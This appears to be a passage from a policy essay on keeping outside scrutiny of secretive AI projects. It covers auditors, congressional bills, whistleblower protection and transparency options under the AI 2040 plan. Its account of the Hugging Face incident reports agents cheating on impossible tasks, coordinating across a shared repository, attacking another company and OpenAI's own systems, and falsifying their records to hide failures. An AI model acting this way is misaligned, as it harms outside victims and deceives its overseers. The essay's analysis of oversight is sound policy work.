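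In this case, a legislature couldn't see the evidence even though nobody had classified anything. The US Congress could issue a subpoena. The journalist Kelsey Piper has urged it to do so, and Mowshowitz agrees. If the assessment had been classified, METR might have lost even its right to announce that something was missing.

### The Hugging Face break-in

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, some of them copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how some of them accidentally received impossible tasks and began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 found each other through a shared software repository, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently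 to learn how the test was scored.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the attack was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Tests tied to a launch, whether by customers, the British institute or American officials, would therefore have missed it. The public found out because the agents attacked another company, which announced the attack.

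OpenAI then invited two METR employees and Greenblatt to investigate. They spent six days at the company over three visits, and OpenAI chose which dates they could examine. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public one, so they had to paraphrase the others. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free model use for their experiments.

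Until their third visit, the investigators assumed that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of the project, when it was an agent's name. By then OpenAI had also given them a fuller set of transcripts, because they had complained about gaps. There was still far too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also worked out how to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained some falsified passages, all on a small scale. These agents were already trying to hide their failures, which is the behavior Kokotajlo's fourth premise concerns.

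Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the investigators' 91-page report appeared on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account and did not check its claims. They admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected their judgement calls about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for setting restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a thorough inquiry needs, including being able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar behaviour.

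OpenAI's agents also compromised some of the company's own infrastructure after the attack, and there had been earlier incidents during training. METR's investigation covered neither. OpenAI described them at Black Hat, a security conference. The public therefore has 91 pages of independent analysis of the part that had an outside victim, but mainly OpenAI's own account of the rest.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can demand internal records that METR never saw. If OpenAI had been working on a classified project, the government could have asked the court to exclude those records. Hugging Face would still have known that it had been attacked, but perhaps not by whom, and nobody outside would have heard about the agents that broke into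 OpenAI's own computers.

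## How outside checks could survive

Proposals for keeping some scrutiny of a secret AI project range from a committee inside the laboratory, which would tell the public nothing, to publishing almost all AI research as it happens. A government that wants secrecy would more readily accept the proposals that disclose less, but those would also do less to expose the government's own mistakes.

### Committees and access rules inside the laboratory

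Stix and colleagues propose that each company set up an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. The two bodies would supervise decisions to use a powerful new model in-house and enforce the company's safety policies with monitoring software and human reviewers. A usage policy would set out who may use the model and under what conditions, with access tiers based on each employee's needs and possibly on security clearance. Before internal use began, the company would write a system card and share it with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. It would also prepare emergency plans with the government in case the other safeguards failed.

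Stix and colleagues don't expect any single measure to be reliable, so they combine several with different weaknesses. They also studied the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, which often limit access and use inside an organisation. Their measures would take up some of a company's staff time and delay each new model. In return, they suggest, the government could help with security and energy supplies.

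The access tiers could backfire by keeping out people who would check the model. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's silo also restricts access, and it admits far more people to improve the model than to check it. A policy that grants access by need should accept checking the model as a valid reason.

Stix and colleagues don't examine what would happen if companies merged with a government project, but they expect many of their concerns to remain the same. The committees they propose would be easy to carry over to such a project because they need no outsiders, but they would probably be weak because officials in a hurry could choose the members. The board of civilian experts that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would be stronger, because the law would require its consent. Leaving its seats empty would stop the project, so a president would have a strong reason to fill them, though probably with people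 who already agreed with the project's aims.

### Auditors whom the companies hire

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes outside checks, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's name for AI in general. In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described a process in which companies review risks internally, outside auditors and evaluators examine them, and each company's board independently reviews the auditors' reports.

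Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reported that the companies and the government's task force had agreed on an end-of-December deadline for hiring the auditors. Control standards and board reviews would follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force had also told laboratories to report incidents.

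Company directors owe their main duty to the company and its shareholders, so if auditors report only to the boards, the public will learn little except that the audits took place. Listed companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law makes them publish the auditor's opinion, and a regulator can punish auditors for careless work. Without publication or oversight of the auditors, an AI audit would only give the company private advice.

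Auditors also need the freedom to ask about things they don't yet understand. A METR staff member wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this was hard during METR's review of several companies earlier in 2026. Every question needed an obvious connection to misalignment risk, so METR couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the staff member compared the review to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. Lawyers and communications staff went over the answers. For months only a small group at METR could discuss the material, and when more experts saw it, they raised many points the group had missed.

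The post therefore favours embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside the company for a while. These would require more staff time and exposure from companies, and they still depend on an invitation. A classified project would also have to clear each evaluator, so officials could turn away anyone who had been difficult before. Even evaluators with access may not know what to test. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

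### Government evaluators and the bills in Congress

In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary promises go only as far as companies allow. They asked for mandatory independent audits before both internal and external deployment. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills or drafts that would go some way towards this.

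| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backers | Representatives Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Senator Schiff (Democrat) | Representative Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Safety requirements | Standards that the government sets | Approval before release | No binding federal standards |

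Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would allow the most scrutiny inside laboratories because its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. CAISI, the government's testing body, could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. The office of Rep. Sara Jacobs also lists civil penalties in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

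In the *AI 2027* scenario, a rule requiring approval before release would have covered Agent-3-mini in July but missed Agent-3 and Agent-4, which OpenBrain did not release. Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would have seen Agent-4 before the company put it to work. They might still have approved it, since OpenBrain's own researchers found only ambiguous evidence against it after weeks of use, but people outside the company would have known it existed.

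Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. At a research progress multiplier of 10, that delay would cover 15 years of human-paced research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but without the embedded evaluators meant to detect an emergency.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the effectiveness of a requirement to test before release is limited by CAISI's staffing. It suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry, which would have to be built from nothing. If the government were itself the developer, private auditors would have an advantage because they could at least resign and explain why, within the limits of their clearances.

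Companies are also trying to shape the law. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought the bill might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

Government evaluators would adapt to classification more easily than other outside checks, because the government can give its own employees security clearances. But they report to the Commerce Secretary, who serves the same President who would be directing the project, and Congress could exempt a defence programme from rules for companies. Congress did something similar with nuclear power, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses commercial reactors but the Energy Department largely regulates its own weapons plants. A law meant to survive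 a government takeover would have to explicitly cover government projects and require the evaluators to report to Congress as well as to the Secretary.

### Employees who report problems

Whistleblower protection costs little and helps with the problem METR had, because employees know which questions an auditor should have asked. The protections for AI staff so far are narrow. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to California's law reduced the number of people it protects. The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who finds a hidden test result might not be protected. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would forbid retaliation against AI workers nationwide who report dangers to federal officials or Congress.

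Such laws would help less at a classified laboratory than at a private one, because employees of a classified laboratory may report only to cleared recipients. Reformers could name a few cleared officials outside the executive branch, such as staff of a congressional committee, who may always receive reports about a frontier AI project. They could also add signs of misalignment to the list of protected subjects, so that an employee would not first have to prove a specific danger, and let a judge review any decision to revoke a whistleblower's clearance.

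All this would leave the public no better informed. Committee members who heard about a problem could ask questions in private and cut the project's budget, but couldn't lawfully tell their constituents why. The arrangement relies on legislators acting without public pressure, and during the Manhattan Project the few legislators who knew mostly helped keep the secret.

### Telling the public and admitting researchers

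In his essay against secret training, Kokotajlo wants developers to report their internal models' capabilities publicly, publish safety cases and give thousands of outside researchers access to the models. The weights and many of the training methods could stay secret.

Regular reports would shorten the time in which a company can pull ahead unnoticed. If a company with a research progress multiplier of 10 reported monthly, the public would be at most about ten months of human-paced algorithmic research behind, compared with 30 to 90 months under the delay Kokotajlo considers typical. The reports would have to be specific, since a company can describe an almost twofold speed-up as "less than twofold".

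Published safety cases would let outsiders check the argument even if they couldn't check all the evidence. The safety case for Agent-5 in *AI 2027* doesn't prove what the model intends, and a careful reader could find that gap without access to the model.

Giving researchers access would provide independent evidence but use some computing power. Monitoring would reduce the risk of misuse, though a few spies would probably gain access.

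The AI Futures Project has since suggested a complementary rule that would limit the gap between a company's internal models and the ones it releases. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes much else that the group proposes but favors this idea because it would give outsiders and insiders access to roughly equal intelligence. A company could comply either by releasing models sooner or by waiting longer to use them internally. The rule would be awkward for a model like Claude Mythos Preview, so it would probably need an exception for dangerous abilities. A developer that wanted secrecy would then describe its best model as dangerous, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2.

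State law already requires some reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws could not survive a federal takeover intact, because a state cannot regulate the federal government's own operations.

A state-run project could still publish a safety case with the military details in a secret annex, or announce that its AI now does most of its research. Giving thousands of outside researchers access would be harder. Millions of Americans hold security clearances, so vetting a few thousand more people is feasible, but vetting takes months and would exclude many of the foreign scientists who work on alignment.

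### AI 2040 and the agreement behind it

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes the most open arrangement anyone has worked out in detail. Unlike *AI 2027*, it recommends a course of action that the group considers plausible enough to aim for. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, describes a plan that depends entirely on agreement between the US and Chinese governments. Both governments first take control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They then trace existing chips through sales records and by finding the huge data centres that hold most of them. The group behind the plan estimates that this would locate 98.5% of the chips. The two governments move those chips to licensed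 data centres, where each side's auditors can inspect the other's work, so neither has to trust the other. China accepts partly because it is behind and an enforced tie suits it.

A supplement on transparency sets three conditions for what the countries reveal. Each government must be able to verify how the other uses its computing power. Model weights must be safe even from the intelligence services of major states. Ordinary people must keep access to frontier models. The group thinks this access may be the most important kind of transparency, because people learn much more from using a model than from reading about its test results.

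### Four levels of openness

Under total research transparency, the option the group recommends, nearly all AI research becomes public at once, including algorithms, code and documentation. Companies still own the data centres but use separate ones for research and for serving customers. At the research sites, one database holds the weights, the models' internal activity, some training data and some settings, and no human can look inside it. A second holds everything else, including the models' written reasoning, and anybody may ask for material from it. A public record lists everything that goes in or out of each site.

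The site limits outgoing data to about one megabyte per second to protect the model weights. People bid for a share of this capacity, and everything sent out also goes into the free public record. Anyone can buy computing time inside and run the same experiments the company's researchers could run, including tests on partly trained models. The AI systems that do AI research stay at the research sites, under the tightest controls.

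It is worth checking how much protection the limit gives. A model of three terabytes, the size in *AI 2027*, would take

3,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 3,000,000 seconds

or about 35 days to copy out if a thief controlled the entire connection. Everybody would see that happening. If the thief could hide the weights in only 1% of the traffic, the theft would take more than nine years. The limit therefore depends on people examining the public record for hidden data, and on models being large.

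Filtered transparency puts the researchers and the computers inside a guarded boundary, with American and Chinese auditors who can see enough to verify the agreement. Model weights may leave for the data centres that serve customers. Reports may leave after both governments approve them, with whatever redactions they agree on. The group expects most leaks to come from researchers going in and out.

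Algorithmic security closes that gap by keeping researchers and auditors on site and forbidding them to send information out. Customers would still get models, but outsiders would have to trust the auditors' judgement almost completely. Without the Chinese auditors, this arrangement would look much like Aschenbrenner's Project.

The remaining option is to halt research that needs a lot of computing power. Officials would enforce the halt by requiring owners to declare their chips and by inspecting sites. They would have no new algorithms to hide or safety cases to debate. The group treats a longer shutdown as a separate plan, Plan S, though *AI 2040* includes a pause of about six months in 2029.

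### What would leak

The group roughly guessed how much algorithmic progress would reach covert projects under each option that allows research. Its members say they are not security experts and would welcome better estimates. Some progress would leak even under confinement. Total transparency wouldn't leak everything, because some progress consists of huge collections of training tasks or methods that only work with a great many chips.

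The guesses are easier to interpret in terms of what a covert project could do with them. If progress adds up in doublings, then

gain for the covert project = (total improvement in algorithms)^(share that leaks)

| Option | Share that leaks | Gain if algorithms improve 10-fold | Gain if they improve 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 4.7 times | 102 times |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 3.0 times | 26 times |
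| Algorithmic security | 14% | 1.4 times | 2.6 times |

The last two columns are illustrations, not the group's forecasts. After a tenfold improvement, a covert project with 1% of the world's chips would do only about three times better under total transparency than under algorithmic security. After a thousandfold improvement, it would do about 39 times better, and its chips would be worth as much as all the world's chips were when the agreement began. This helps explain why the plan also tries to hold back algorithmic progress and let models improve mainly through more computing power, which can't leak.

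### Why the group prefers publication

The group worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. The two governments would have to decide which abilities are too dangerous, which training methods to ban and whether a safety case is sound. If the research is secret, a few officials make these decisions, and the only technical experts who know the latest results work for the regulated companies. Letting rival companies inspect each other would help, since each would gladly report another's recklessness, but all of them would be biased against strict rules for the whole industry. Publishing the research lets anyone analyse the evidence, including judges and legislators, who can then see whether a regulator is protecting the public or punishing a company it dislikes.

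Publishing algorithms would also weaken the motive to race. A company's main advantage is its algorithms, so it has a reason to develop methods that make its models stronger but harder to understand, such as reasoning that is no longer readable text. If every rival could copy such a method at once, the company would gain little from it. Under filtered transparency, the company would keep this incentive and would also want to persuade the auditors that its method is harmless.

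Finally, the group wants to prevent anyone from secretly training AI systems to serve a company or a government. An auditor might miss such training or share the politics behind it, whereas a public record would preserve evidence of it. Someone hiding the training can guess what a few overworked auditors will look for, but can't predict every analysis the public might run.

They concede that companies might avoid research that makes them look bad, such as experiments on their models' misbehaviour, if they couldn't keep the results private. This drawback is easy to underestimate, because these are the experiments outsiders would most want to see.

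A larger covert project could reverse the choice of openness over secrecy. Alexander reports the group's estimate that a project with the missing 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. But if the governments signed their agreement in the middle of an intelligence explosion, that project would start with much better algorithms, and publication might be too dangerous. Better security would also strengthen the case for secrecy, since the group recommends openness partly because it thinks keeping algorithms from a major state is extremely difficult. The case for secrecy would also be stronger if regulators were unusually competent and independent.

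The calculation would change even more without an agreement. The group weighs the benefits of openness against the danger from a hidden project with around 1% of the chips. Without a deal, published algorithms would go to Chinese laboratories that are openly using all their chips. The estimates therefore don't support the United States publishing its algorithms on its own if there is no agreement, and Kokotajlo's more limited proposals suit that situation better.

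### Objections to the plan

Critics of total transparency disagree about what secrecy is for. Governments usually want to keep algorithms from foreign rivals, but one reader of the plan wanted to restrict algorithms to slow everybody down. He feared that researchers would publish a learning algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, so controlling data centres would no longer help. He proposed clearances and criminal penalties for researchers who spread such ideas, and suggested stationing American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories.

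Another reader pointed out that both governments would then have the algorithm and could each run it in secret. One of the plan's authors answered that restricting speech would make the public worse at judging risks and safety cases, but was open to restrictions if the political will existed and someone found a way to limit the damage. The disagreement depends on whether a dangerous breakthrough would need a lot of computing power. If it wouldn't, publishing it is reckless, and sharing the secret between two governments is only somewhat safer.

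The researcher Tom Davidson has raised a different security problem. The plan lets the world build up enormous computing power while keeping most of it out of AI research. If the agreement collapsed, countries could quickly redirect the chips, and under total transparency they would already have most of the algorithms.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the agreement itself. Under the plan, which imitates nuclear deterrence, each country would be able to destroy the other's AI computing power and would expect retaliation. But the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before that point. When a Chinese company makes a risky discovery in 2031, the presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. Governments would hesitate to make their economies vulnerable under these terms. The critic adds in a later comment that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would argue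 about whether an AI project had become dangerous.

The critic also doubts that China would want the deal. He estimates that American models are about eight months ahead, but lists many technologies in which China leads, from batteries to industrial robots, so Beijing may not believe that it is losing. One of the plan's authors replied that if China catches up, the United States will have more reason to sign, because whoever is falling behind wants an agreement. The author also defended leaving procedures open, arguing that even case-by-case bargaining with full information is better than the present situation.

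His remaining objection, about privacy, bears directly on outside checks. Governments would monitor the data centres that run almost all AI. The plan caps the computing power for fully private use at the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips (an Nvidia AI chip from 2022), while the cap for other use is 100 billion, a million times as much. A government that could read what journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians ask their AI systems could also find their sources. The author replied that the plan would still work with much more private use, and that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives. A reader was unconvinced and asked why governments strong enough to carry out the plan wouldn't carry it out without the privacy.

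### Whether a secretive government would agree

The AI Futures Project itself expects the leading companies and much of the American executive branch to oppose total transparency. According to a Planned Obsolescence post, total transparency would require the government to force the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the country to surrender much of its lead over China. The post expects a more limited system of outside auditors instead, and acknowledges that it would not be as good.

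A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the story had skipped the most likely outcome, a government takeover of the AI companies. If voters are frightened and dislike these companies, a politician can outdo every rival by promising to take them over. The reader also doubted that any government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. A government that owned the laboratories could still sign an agreement with China, and auditors under that agreement might know more about the American project than Congress did. Filtered transparency would allow this if the public reports were short enough.

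The existing record isn't encouraging. The Trump administration has pressed companies to hire auditors and report incidents, but it has also withheld a seven-page framework requested under the Freedom of Information Act. It seems willing to learn more about the companies but reluctant to make more public, so it is realistic to hope for embedded evaluators but not for published training code. Congress could require public reports and protect whistleblowers, but the President would have to sign the bill, or two-thirds of both houses would have to override a veto.
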